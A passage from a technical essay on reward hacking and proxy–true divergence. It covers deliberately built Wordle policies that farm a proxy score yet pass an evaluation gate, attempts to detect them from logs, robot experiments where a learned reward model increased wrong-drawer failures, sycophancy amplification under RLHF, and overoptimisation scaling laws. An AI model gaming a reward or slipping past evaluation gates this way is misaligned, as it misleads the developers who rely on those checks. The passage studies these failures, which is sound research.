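The first student learned only half of the lesson. It solved just 21.3% of its games, but its proxy score of 0.409 was 0.002 below the level that Gate 2 required. The cause was the teacher's temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it prefers high-scoring words. In the standard formula, the probability of choosing a word is proportional to

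$$e^{\text{score}/T},$$

where $T$ is the temperature. With $T$ at 0.05, the 0.3 deduction makes a possible answer about 400 times less likely than an otherwise equal word. But the scores of two words that could not be the answer often differed by only 0.01 to 0.03. A difference of 0.02 makes the better word only 1.5 times as likely as the other. The student therefore saw a very clear example of how to avoid winning and a very faint one of how to collect yellow tiles.

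Lowering the temperature to 0.01 makes the better of those two words about seven times as likely. The new teacher had a proxy score of 0.568. HF, a student trained on 16,000 of the teacher's examples, passed Gate 2. It had a proxy score of 0.521 but solved only 12.5% of its games. HF-lite, a milder version trained on 4,000 examples, solved 24%.

Any developer would notice damage on that scale, so Roussel rewrote the teacher to farm for the first few turns and then try to solve the word. A teacher that farmed for four turns still solved 96% of its games, presumably because the feedback from four guesses usually rules out most of the 156 words on the list. Its student appeared to pass Gate 2 at first, but the fall in its graded score did not recur when Roussel repeated the run. A teacher that farmed for five turns had only one guess left and solved 82% of its games. Its student, HL3, clearly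 passed Gate 2 but solved slightly fewer games than the starting policy.

The remaining option was to farm for between four and five turns. Students of these teachers solved fewer games than the teachers did, by 18 to 30 percentage points, so Roussel worked backwards from the desired student and concluded that the teacher would need to solve about 90% of its games with a graded score of 0.22 or less. Farming for "4.5 turns" came very close, at 89% and 0.218. This teacher farmed for four turns, chose its fifth guess from an even mixture of the farming and solving strategies, and used any remaining turn to solve. HL5, the model with the 64.5% success rate, was trained on 12,000 of this teacher's examples.

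| Policy | Success rate | Graded score | Yellow-heavy proxy, average per turn | Mean turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.530 | 0.245 | 0.390 | 5.01 |
| Policy A | 0.580 | 0.256 | 0.396 | 4.97 |
| HL5 | 0.645 | 0.207 | 0.527 | 5.35 |
| HL3 | 0.520 | 0.141 | 0.522 | 5.64 |
| HF-lite | 0.240 | 0.101 | 0.442 | Not reported |
| HF | 0.125 | 0.047 | 0.521 | Not reported |

The starting policy, policy A and HL5 played the same secret words in the same evaluation, so their rows are directly comparable. The other three rows include results from earlier evaluations, so comparisons with them are only approximate.

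HL5 wins more games than the starting policy but takes more guesses to do so, and it loses more credit for slowness than it gains from the extra wins. Its guesses also fit the clues less well, with Roussel's measure of consistency falling from 0.528 for the starting policy to 0.412 for HL5. We would expect this from a player that spends its early turns on yellow tiles.

HL5, HL3 and HF have almost the same proxy score, but their success rates run from 64.5% down to 12.5%. A developer who checked only the success rate would have rejected HF at once, probably hesitated over HL3, and approved HL5. The difference between HL3 and HL5 comes largely from half a turn of farming in the teacher's program.

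The proxy score is no better for distinguishing good policies from bad ones. HL5 had a proxy score of 0.527, close to the 0.516 of the improved player that had the second course of solving examples. But the improved player's graded score was 0.527, more than twice HL5's 0.207.

### Looking for hacked policies in old records

Roussel built these policies to find out whether a hacked policy could be detected from records of an older policy's games before anyone ran it. The method, importance sampling, weights each recorded game according to how likely the new policy would have been to make the same guesses. The records were 2,000 games by policy A, with 15% of the guesses made at random. Effective sample size is the share of those games that still count after the weighting. For a harmless variant of policy A it was 0.64, equivalent to about 1,280 games, and Roussel treated any estimate based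 on less than 0.05 as unreliable. It was 0.00 for all three hacked policies in this test (HF, HF-lite and HL5), but only 0.03 for the improved player, because the measure reflects how differently a policy plays, and a much better player also plays differently. The policy that had declined on both scores had 0.12, so the measure did not flag it. Roussel then compared HL5 with a harmless policy whose weights varied by a similar amount, using six statistics from the records. None of the six passed a test set in advance, which required a statistic to follow the estimated gap between proxy and graded score clearly more closely than it followed distance from policy A. The share of a policy's guesses that policy A would almost never make looked more promising. It was at most 0.05 for the harmless and improved policies and at least 0.15 for the hacked ones, but Roussel did not test it on a good player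 with unusual habits. In a related project, EleutherAI used importance sampling to look for early signs of reward hacking during training, but early on its estimates of how often exploits occurred were too low by orders of magnitude.

### How far the result generalises

HL5 proves that the pattern can occur, even with a proxy that passed a sensible check. The evidence comes from one very small model, one word game with 156 possible answers and one flawed proxy. An accidental rerun of HL5's recipe gave identical results, but it used the same random choices, so we don't know how much the outcome would change with different ones.

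The experiment is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training would produce such a policy. HL5 learned by imitating a teacher that optimised the proxy reward, rather than by optimising that reward itself. Roussel had adjusted the teacher until its graded score was low enough and its success rate high enough to give the intended result.

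## The arithmetic of a rising success rate and a falling graded score

HL5 won more games than the starting policy and still earned less credit, because its average win was worth less. If a failure scores zero, the average graded score $G$ is the success rate $S$ multiplied by $q$, the average score of the successes alone:

$$G = S \times q.$$

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* doesn't give the score for a lost game, but it is probably zero, because the graded score replaced a reward that counted only wins. If so, the starting policy averaged 0.245/0.530 = 0.462 per win, and HL5 averaged 0.207/0.645 = 0.321. The game lengths are consistent with this drop. If every lost game used all six guesses, the starting policy's wins took 4.1 guesses on average and HL5's took 5.0.

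### Extra wins against slower wins

We can split the change in $G$ into a part due to the extra wins and a part due to their lower quality:

$$\Delta G = \bar{q}\,\Delta S + \bar{S}\,\Delta q,$$

where a bar means the average of the values before and after training. For HL5, the extra wins add 0.392 × 0.115, or about 0.045. The lower quality removes 0.588 × 0.141, or about 0.083. The sum is −0.038, the fall that Roussel measured. Averaging the before and after values is only a convention. If we value the extra wins at the starting policy's quality instead, the two parts become +0.053 and −0.091, with the same total.

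The formula also gives the point where the two effects cancel. With a success rate of 64.5%, HL5's quality per win could have dropped from 0.462 to 0.380 without lowering the graded score. At its actual quality of 0.321, HL5 would have needed to solve about 76% of its games to match the starting policy's graded score.

Two of Roussel's other policies, both reruns of the recipe whose teacher farmed for four turns, came close to this balance. They solved 78.0% and 77.3% of their games and scored about 0.33 and 0.34 per win. Their graded scores were within 0.002 of the starting policy's. Their wins were worth little more than HL5's, but they won enough games to offset the low score per win.

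The same arithmetic applies wherever failures score zero. *HPC-Bench* (2026), a test of code for high-performance computing, assigns a speedup of zero to any incorrect program. *GPUPhysBench* (2026) does the same for physics simulations that fail its checks. A model can therefore write more working programs and still lower its average speedup if enough of them run slowly.

*Prism-GRPO* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper, uses a "calibrated" success rate that gives less credit for a success if the robot touched things it shouldn't have. In one simulated task, the robot had to lift a can and place it beside a pot. RL-ZVP, a rival training method, had a higher raw success rate than the paper's own method, but a large part of it disappeared after calibration. Some attempts counted as successes even though the robot had left the can where it was and shoved the pot towards it, because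 the success check used only the objects' final positions.

### Which instances cause the fall

To find out where a fall in $G$ comes from, we can sort the instances into four groups: solved by both policies, newly solved, newly lost, and solved by neither. If instance $i$ scores $g_i$ before training and $g_i'$ after it, and there are $n$ instances, then

$$\Delta G = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{\text{both}} (g_i' - g_i) + \sum_{\text{newly solved}} g_i' - \sum_{\text{newly lost}} g_i\right].$$

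Instances that neither policy solves contribute nothing to the change in $G$. Newly solved instances can only raise $G$, since they start from zero. A fall in $G$ must therefore come from instances that both policies solve but the new one solves less well, from instances that only the old policy solves, or from both.

Suppose a coding assistant attempts ten tasks. It earns 1 point for each task it finishes, minus 0.2 points for each hour the task took. If it hasn't finished a task after four hours, it gives up and earns nothing for that task. Training changes its scores as follows.

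| Number of tasks | Group | Score before | Score after | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved by both | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Solved by both | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Solved by both | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| 2 | Newly solved | 0 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| 3 | Solved by neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate rises from 50% to 70%, while the average score falls from 0.28 to 0.20. The two newly finished tasks add 0.4 points in total, but the five tasks that the assistant could already do lose 1.2.

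The same pattern can appear without any slowdown if the assistant starts failing tasks it used to finish. If it stopped finishing the task that used to score 0.8 and began finishing two others at 0.2 each, the success rate would rise by ten percentage points and the average score would fall by 0.04. The difference should matter to a developer, because an assistant that has become slower at everything may still be usable for work without a deadline, but one that now fails at a task it used to do quickly is a problem for anyone who relied on it for that task.

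HL5 solved 129 of the 200 words and the starting policy solved 106, so the newly solved words outnumbered the newly lost ones by 23. We know only this net figure because Roussel did not publish scores for individual words. Both policies choose their guesses partly by chance, so even the same policy playing twice would solve some words in one run and miss them in the other.

### Lower quality per success can be harmless

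The opposite mistake is to reject a policy that has improved. Suppose the coding assistant keeps its original scores on the first five tasks and also finishes two more at 0.2 each. No task gets worse, and the overall average rises from 0.28 to 0.32. But the average score of the finished tasks falls from 0.56 to 0.46, because it now includes two hard tasks that used to be left out.

This is a composition effect, in which the average changes because the set of instances it covers has changed. A developer who tracked only how long finished tasks took would conclude that the assistant had slowed down. The product formula has the same weakness. Here the formula counts a loss of about 0.06 as lower quality, though the assistant did nothing worse than before. The quality term describes the successes as a group, so a drop in it doesn't establish that any particular instance got worse.

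A fall in $G$ is better evidence, because $G$ covers every instance and cannot fall unless the score on at least one instance falls. If HL5 had done no worse on any word, its graded score would have been at least 0.245 and its quality per win at least 0.380, even if the extra wins had earned almost nothing. Its actual quality per win was 0.321, so extra wins on hard words cannot explain the whole drop.

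### A success rate is one cut-off among many

The choice of what counts as a success is a choice of cut-off. Let $S(t)$ be the share of instances that score above $t$. The ordinary success rate is $S(0)$, provided that every success earns some credit. For scores between 0 and 1, the average is the area under this curve:

$$G = \int_0^1 S(t)\,dt, \qquad \Delta G = \int_0^1 \big[S_{\pi}(t) - S_{\pi_0}(t)\big]\,dt.$$

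This is because an instance that scores 0.6 counts as a success at every cut-off from 0 to 0.6, so it adds 0.6 to the area before we divide by the number of instances. The change in the average is the area between the two policies' curves, counted as negative wherever the new curve is lower. The curves for the ten coding tasks are as follows.

| What counts as a success | Cut-off $t$ | Before | After | Change |
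|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished within four hours | 0 | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Finished within three hours | 0.2 | 50% | 30% | −20 points |
| Finished within two hours | 0.4 | 30% | 0% | −30 points |
| Finished within one hour | 0.6 | 10% | 0% | −10 points |

Each row covers 0.2 of the scale, so the changes add up to 0.2 × (0.20 − 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.10) = −0.08, which matches the fall in the average. A developer with a three-hour limit would have seen the success rate drop from 50% to 30% and rejected the new assistant.

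Evaluations of GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, often report several cut-offs for this reason. *KernelBench* (2025) introduced $fast_p$, the share of tasks for which a model's kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the standard PyTorch version. Setting $p$ to zero gives the correctness rate. Its designers wanted to compare a model that writes a few very fast kernels with one that writes many slow ones.

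In one training run, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Kernel*, found that the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as the PyTorch version rose steadily, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped improving after about 100 steps. The model often replaced a trivial part of the calculation and left the rest to PyTorch, which gave a correct kernel with almost no gain in speed. Because the stricter measure stalled without falling, this was not divergence, but anyone who followed only the looser measure would have overestimated the progress.

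A cut-off is especially unreliable when many results fall close to it. *GPUPhysBench* counts a program as faster than the reference only if its speedup exceeds 1.05, because a speedup just above 1 could be timing noise.

### When no cut-off can mislead

The new policy stochastically dominates the old one if its curve is at or above the old one's everywhere and strictly above it somewhere. It then does at least as well under any cut-off, and under any graded score that gives better results at least as much credit as worse ones. Dominance compares only shares, so it doesn't guarantee that every instance improved. Two policies could have identical curves while succeeding on different tasks.

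Dominance is uncommon in practice. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, plotted these curves for algorithms that learn to play Atari games and found that the curves often cross, sometimes more than once. For instance, IQN seemed better than Rainbow at reaching scores of at least twice the human average, but worse at reaching lower scores.

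Nielsen (2015), in *Achievement Gap Estimates and Deviations from Cardinal Comparability*, notes that when the curves cross, so that neither set of results dominates, there is always an increasing scale that favours the first set and another that favours the second. This matters for HL5 because the curves must cross if the success rate rises while the graded score falls. The new curve starts above the old one and has to drop below it somewhere for the total area to shrink. No verdict on this pattern therefore holds on every reasonable scale.

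### The same problem in school testing

Education researchers met this problem long before people trained language models. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, a US law signed in 2002, the main measure of a school was the share of its pupils who scored above a cut-off called "proficient". Ho (2008) criticised reliance on that statistic in *The problem with “proficiency”*.

In a hypothetical class of ten pupils, the cut-off for proficiency is 60. Three pupils score 90, two score 70, four score 58 and one scores 30. The teacher then concentrates on the pupils just below the cut-off. The four at 58 rise to 62, the three at 90 fall to 80, and the other scores do not change. The share of proficient pupils rises from 50% to 90%, but the class average falls from 67.2 to 65.8.

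Holland (2002), in *Two Measures of Change in the Gaps Between the CDFs*, examined two common ways to compare groups of pupils. One compares the shares above a cut-off, which is the vertical distance between the groups' cumulative distribution curves. The other compares the scores at a given percentile, such as the median, which is the horizontal distance. The two can easily give different impressions. If every pupil in a school gains four points, every percentile rises by four, but the share above the cut-off rises only by the share of pupils who were within four points below it.

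Nielsen measured how far a test's scale would have to be wrong to reverse some well-known findings. In one survey, the gap in reading scores between black and white pupils would change sign only if the true and observed scales differed by at least two standard deviations somewhere. But a difference of 0.15 standard deviations could reverse the estimated trend in the reading gap between richer and poorer pupils. It took a much smaller error to reverse a small change in a gap than to reverse a large gap. HL5's fall of 0.038 is a small change between two curves that cross, which raises the question of how much speed has to matter before HL5 counts as worse.

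### The break-even weight

Suppose the value of a policy is a mixture of its success rate and its graded score:

$$V = (1 - w)\,S + w\,G.$$

At $w = 0$ only winning matters. At $w = 1$ the graded score decides everything, though winning still counts because a lost game earns nothing. If $S$ rises and $G$ falls, the two policies have equal value at

$$w^* = \frac{\Delta S}{\Delta S - \Delta G}.$$

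For HL5, the break-even weight on the graded score is 0.115/0.153, or about 0.75, so HL5 is worse than the starting policy only if the graded score gets more weight than that. With equal weights, HL5 scores 0.426 and the starting policy 0.388. Someone who only needs the word solved within six guesses should prefer HL5, since it solves 11 or 12 more games per hundred.

This doesn't change the finding of proxy–true divergence, which depends only on the stated graded score, but it does limit what a developer should conclude from that finding. The conclusion also depends on which policy HL5 is compared with. Policy A, which was trained on an honest reward, is a stronger alternative than the starting policy, and HL5 is worse than policy A once $w$ exceeds about 0.57.

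The break-even weight of 0.75 is equivalent to adding a flat 0.33 points to the graded score for every win. The starting policy's average win earns 0.46 on that score. Anyone who thinks solving the word deserves a bonus larger than 0.33 should prefer HL5.

Developers of kernel-writing models have rewarded correct kernels quite differently. *Kevin* (2025) describes a reward in which a correct kernel earns 0.3 plus its speedup, while Liu and colleagues used 1 plus the speedup, capped at 3. Suppose one model gets 50% of its kernels right, with an average speedup of 1.5, and another gets 80% right, with an average of 0.8. The faster model scores higher under the first formula, 0.90 to 0.88, and the more reliable one scores higher under the second, 1.44 to 1.25. Kevin's developers picked their weights by testing which worked best in training, so the weights are weak evidence of how much speed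 is worth to users.

A reward can rank every success above every failure and still let a fall in average quality cancel a rise in the success rate. Deng and colleagues multiply a quality score between 0 and 1 by a weight $\lambda$ of less than 1 and add the result to the success reward, so that a clumsy success always earns more than a graceful failure. But that guarantee doesn't carry over to averages. With their usual $\lambda$ of 0.2, a large enough fall in average quality could cancel any rise in the success rate of up to 20 percentage points.

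A developer who reports a break-even weight should also report the two changes behind it and the scale for partial credit, because readers can't interpret the weight without them. The developer should also give a range for the weight. With the same rise in HL5's success rate, a true fall in the graded score of 0.01 would put the break-even weight at 0.92, and a fall of 0.06 would put it at 0.66. There is no break-even weight when both measures move in the same direction. Policy A beat the starting policy on both measures and HF did worse on both, so Policy A would rank above the starting policy and HF below it under any weighting of the two.

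## How optimisation produces the divergence, and the robot drawer experiment

HL5 learned to waste guesses by copying a program, so we can learn little from it about how optimising a reward might lead a policy to do worse work. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in a robot. They used reinforcement learning to train it to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, with a reward that a neural network computed from camera images. After training, the robot opened the middle drawer more often, but also opened the wrong drawer more often. The explanation starts from a formula for the policy that scores best under a KL penalty.

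### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt or scene, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the starting policy's probability of output $y$, and $r(y)$ the proxy reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Now build a new policy by multiplying each starting probability by the exponential of its reward, then dividing by the total so that the probabilities add up to one:

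$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \log Z$. If we substitute this for $r$ in the first expression, it becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ matches $\pi_\beta$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_\beta$ is the best policy. This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. Its strength is $1/\beta$, so a larger penalty gives a weaker tilt.

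We can apply the same formula to whole groups of outputs, such as all the successes. Let $p_0(c)$ be the starting share of outcome $c$, $\bar r_c$ its mean reward, and $\bar r$ the mean reward over everything the starting policy does. For a weak tilt, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the new share is approximately

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right].$$

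An outcome therefore becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. A bad outcome can become more common without outscoring success, because many failures that score even lower than it does may be holding the overall mean down.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived this condition to explain why training on human preferences can make chat assistants more likely to agree with a user's false beliefs. Their main theorem applies to any measure of behaviour, including a graded score $g$:

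$$\Delta G = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}.$$

For the best policy under the penalty, the graded score falls exactly when it has a negative covariance with the exponentiated reward across the starting policy's outputs. The success rate can rise at the same time, because its covariance with the exponentiated reward can be positive.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the change is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is how often the starting policy shows the behaviour, so a weak tilt hardly increases a behaviour the policy almost never shows. The tilt is also slight when a bad outcome gets little extra reward, as with the averaged Wordle proxies, which rewarded exploitation barely more than good play.

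### Three outcomes at the drawer

In the simulated drawer task, the robot is told to open the middle drawer. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. In most other failures, the robot makes little progress on anything.

The simulator supplies these labels, but the reward doesn't use them. The reward comes from Robometer, a published reward model for robots, which estimates the probability of success from eight camera frames and the instruction.

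The starting policy had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. The table shows its results over 512 attempts, and the share each outcome would have after a tilt of strength 1 if every attempt earned the mean reward for its outcome.

| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward | Share after the tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | about 23% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | about 18% |
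| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | about 58% |

The figure of 0.18 follows from the overall mean of 0.32. The tilt multiplies the three shares by 1.90, 1.84 and 1.20, and dividing by the new total of 1.41 gives the last column. Success has the highest mean reward, but wrong-object failures also average well above 0.32, so both shares grow and the share of other failures shrinks.

Robometer scores the wrong drawer so highly because it detects the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues rescored the same recorded attempts with the instruction changed to "open the top drawer". Attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than wrong-object failures, at 0.75 against 0.60. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, every type of outcome averaged below 0.02.

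### What training did

The robot's policy generates short sequences of movements by gradually refining random noise. Luo and colleagues trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 40 rounds of 126 attempts. Five runs used Robometer's score as the reward, and three used a second learned reward model, RoboReward-8B. Another five used true task completion, measured by how far the middle drawer had opened. Every policy then made 512 attempts, using the same 512 seeds to fix the random conditions.

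| Training reward | Runs | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 ± 3.4 | +10.9 ± 3.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 ± 4.4 | +1.6 ± 3.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 ± 4.7 | +11.6 ± 3.8 |

The ranges are 95% intervals. The comparison with true completion is the most important part of the design, because the two sets of runs shared a starting policy, an algorithm and a training budget. Wrong-object failures rose by 9.2 to 13.5 points in all five Robometer runs, while the change in the completion runs ranged from −0.4 to +4.1 points. Luo and colleagues later added three runs with each reward, and over all eight the difference was 8.3 ± 3.3 points. Both groups of policies ended at nearly the same KL distance from the starting policy, so the Robometer policies did not get worse simply because they moved further from it.

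A developer with the usual evidence would probably have accepted the Robometer policy, because its success rate had risen and Robometer was good overall at telling successes from failures.

The tilt formula accounted for these changes fairly well. Luo and colleagues reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts until the mean reward had risen as much as it did in training. This raised success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2, compared with measured rises of 10.0 and 10.2 over the eight runs. Because they had fitted the strength of the tilt to the reward gain, the comparison tests the mix of outcomes, not the amount of change.

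The formula's predictions can be well off in size. With a different starting policy and a success classifier as the reward, it predicted a 33-point rise in success, but training produced a 16-point rise. Reweighting can only change how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, whereas training can also create new ones.

The effect also appeared on a real robot arm. The team ran the starting policy, three Robometer policies and three completion policies on a physical copy of the cabinet, without further training, for 120 trials per group. Wrong-object failures made up 8.3% of the starting policy's trials, 24.2% of the Robometer policies' and 10.0% of the completion policies'. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the Robometer and completion policies has a wide interval, from about 4 to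 25 points, but it excludes zero.

### How costly the wrong drawer has to be

The success rate in this experiment measures real success, because the simulator checks that the right drawer opened. The decline was mainly in how the policy failed. Whether this is proxy–true divergence depends on how much worse it is to open the wrong drawer than to achieve nothing.

Suppose a success scores 1, an ordinary failure scores 0 and a wrong-object failure scores $-c$. The change in the graded score under Robometer is

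$$\Delta G = 0.102 - 0.109\,c,$$

which is negative only if $c$ is more than about 0.94. A wrong-object failure must therefore cost almost as much as a success is worth. In a kitchen, opening the wrong drawer costs a few seconds, so the trained robot is better than the original. If the robot hands out medicines from the drawers, the wrong one could easily do more harm than a correct delivery does good, and the training has made the robot worse.

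The threshold is uncertain, ranging from about 0.47 if both changes are at the unfavourable ends of their intervals to about 1.86 if both are at the favourable ends. The point estimates give lower thresholds for RoboReward-8B (about 0.51) and the physical robot (about 0.42).

The threshold also depends on whether the penalty applies when the robot opens both drawers. The share of all attempts, including successful ones, in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points. If each of those attempts incurs the penalty, the threshold drops to 0.65.

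Training on true completion gave more successes and fewer wrong-object failures than training on Robometer, so on these estimates it was better for any penalty $c \geq 0$ on wrong-object failures.

### Predictions before training

Explanations are easy to fit to results after the fact, so Luo and colleagues also made predictions in advance, on a second task. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while ignoring a decoy cube, which was either blue or almost the same red. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. Wrong stacks therefore replaced correct stacks rather than other failures.

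The relevant comparison was therefore between wrong and correct stacks. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever of the two reddish cubes the robot used. The team predicted that training would make wrong stacks more common only when a near-red decoy was in that position.

| Arrangement | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before → after |
|---|---|---|
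| Target first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy first | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys both used in training | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on true success eliminated wrong stacks, so the increase came from the reward.

The second arrangement shows why the choice of comparison matters. The policy was in effect choosing between two positions. Wrong stacks from the first position had a mean reward of about 0.52 and correct stacks scored 0.73, so training moved the policy towards the correct ones. Anyone who applied the drawer rule would have predicted an increase in wrong stacks, because their mean reward was well above the overall mean of 0.34. A developer has to work out which outcomes can replace which, and could easily get this wrong on an unfamiliar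 task. Luo and colleagues fixed their comparisons before training, so they could not have chosen them to fit these results.

### When strong optimisation lowers success too

As the tilt gets stronger, low-scoring failures become rare, and further tilting mostly shifts probability between successes and wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues had a second starting policy for the drawer task, which already had some training on learned rewards. For this policy, Robometer's mean score was 0.70 for wrong-object failures and 0.63 for successes. Repeating the earlier calculation at several tilt strengths, again with one reward per outcome, shows how the two policies differ.

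| Tilt strength | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| 6 | 52% | 35% | 45% | 49% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 15% | 85% |

With the first policy, success eventually becomes the most common outcome because its mean reward is slightly higher. With the second, the success rate rises to about 45% and then collapses. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attempts with the same outcome get a range of scores, and a strong tilt favours the highest-scoring attempts. In the study of the second policy, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

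The collapse did happen in a more limited form of training, which kept the robot's network fixed and only learned which of 24 noise patterns to feed into it. In two GRPO runs with Robometer's score as the reward, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts, while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. With true completion as the reward, the same method reached 54 and 58 successes. An ordinary success rate would reveal this kind of damage, but not the damage from weaker optimisation.

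Shapira and colleagues point out that mean rewards can also be a poor guide to what strong optimisation will favour. Suppose good answers always score 0.5, while bad answers score 0 except for one in a hundred that scores 10. The bad answers average only 0.1, so a very weak tilt favours the good ones. At strength 1, however, the rare high scores raise the average multiplier for bad answers to about 221, compared with 1.6 for good ones.

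### Rise and fall in language models

Four years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a similar rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.

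They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these curves fitted the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d).$$

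The constants $a$ and $b$ differ for each method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes the early gains and $b$ the losses that overtake them. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and loses all its gain at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve loses all its gain at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with up to 60,000.

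Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards and less decline. A KL penalty made training settle sooner, much like stopping early, but did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also considered why the gold reward falls. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise were normally distributed with equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real, so the gold reward would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. They attributed the fall mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length after it had stopped helping.

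The gold reward was itself a model's score, so these experiments don't measure any difference between that score and what people want. A developer can avoid Gao's decline by stopping at the peak, but the second drawer policy had no harmless early period. Its wrong-object failures were up by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at the four checkpoints while success was also rising, so stopping early would have reduced both the failures and the gain in success.

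### The geometry of the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall with the same geometry of visit counts and reward arrows that Skalse and colleagues used. The visit counts that policies can reach form a solid with flat faces, because how often a policy can do anything is limited.

Suppose, for example, that a robot chooses how much of a floor to clean, $x$, and how much polish to use, $y$, each between 0 and 1. Its proxy reward, based on the shine in a photograph, is $x + 0.5y$. The owner finds polish slippery and values the result at $x - 0.5y$. The robot starts at $x = y = 0.2$, where the owner's value is 0.1.

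The proxy rises fastest when $x$ and $y$ both increase, with $x$ rising twice as fast as $y$. This also helps the owner at first, because the angle between the two rewards is about 53 degrees and any angle below 90 is enough. At $x = 1$ and $y = 0.6$, the owner's value has reached 0.7 and the floor is completely clean, so the robot can raise the proxy further only by adding polish. Increasing $y$ to 1 raises the proxy from 1.3 to 1.5 but lowers the owner's value to 0.5.

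The drawer calculation has a similar turning point. The three outcome shares must add up to 100%, so once the other failures are nearly gone, the second policy can gain more reward only by replacing successes with wrong-object failures.

Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of proxy and true rewards in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and then fell. The rewards were randomly generated, so this figure doesn't estimate how often the same thing happens in real training. A fall was less likely when the angle between the two rewards was small.

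They also derived a stopping rule that uses a known upper limit $\theta$ on the angle. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of distance drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's arrow. For the floor robot, this threshold is about 0.89. The gain is 1.12 on the first stretch and 0.5 after the turn, so the robot would stop at the turn. The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle could suffer. It also requires an estimate of the angle, which is hard to get for a complicated task.

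### What later work changed

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no neat formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

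The limit on the policy's movement should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit gives up some of the available improvement, and a higher one risks overoptimisation. Each additional comparison also helps less. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling on improvement by only about 41%.

The derivation treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, which is a big simplification. The formula still fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. A reward model with 70 billion parameters provided the true reward in those experiments, so they share the main limitation of Gao's experiments.

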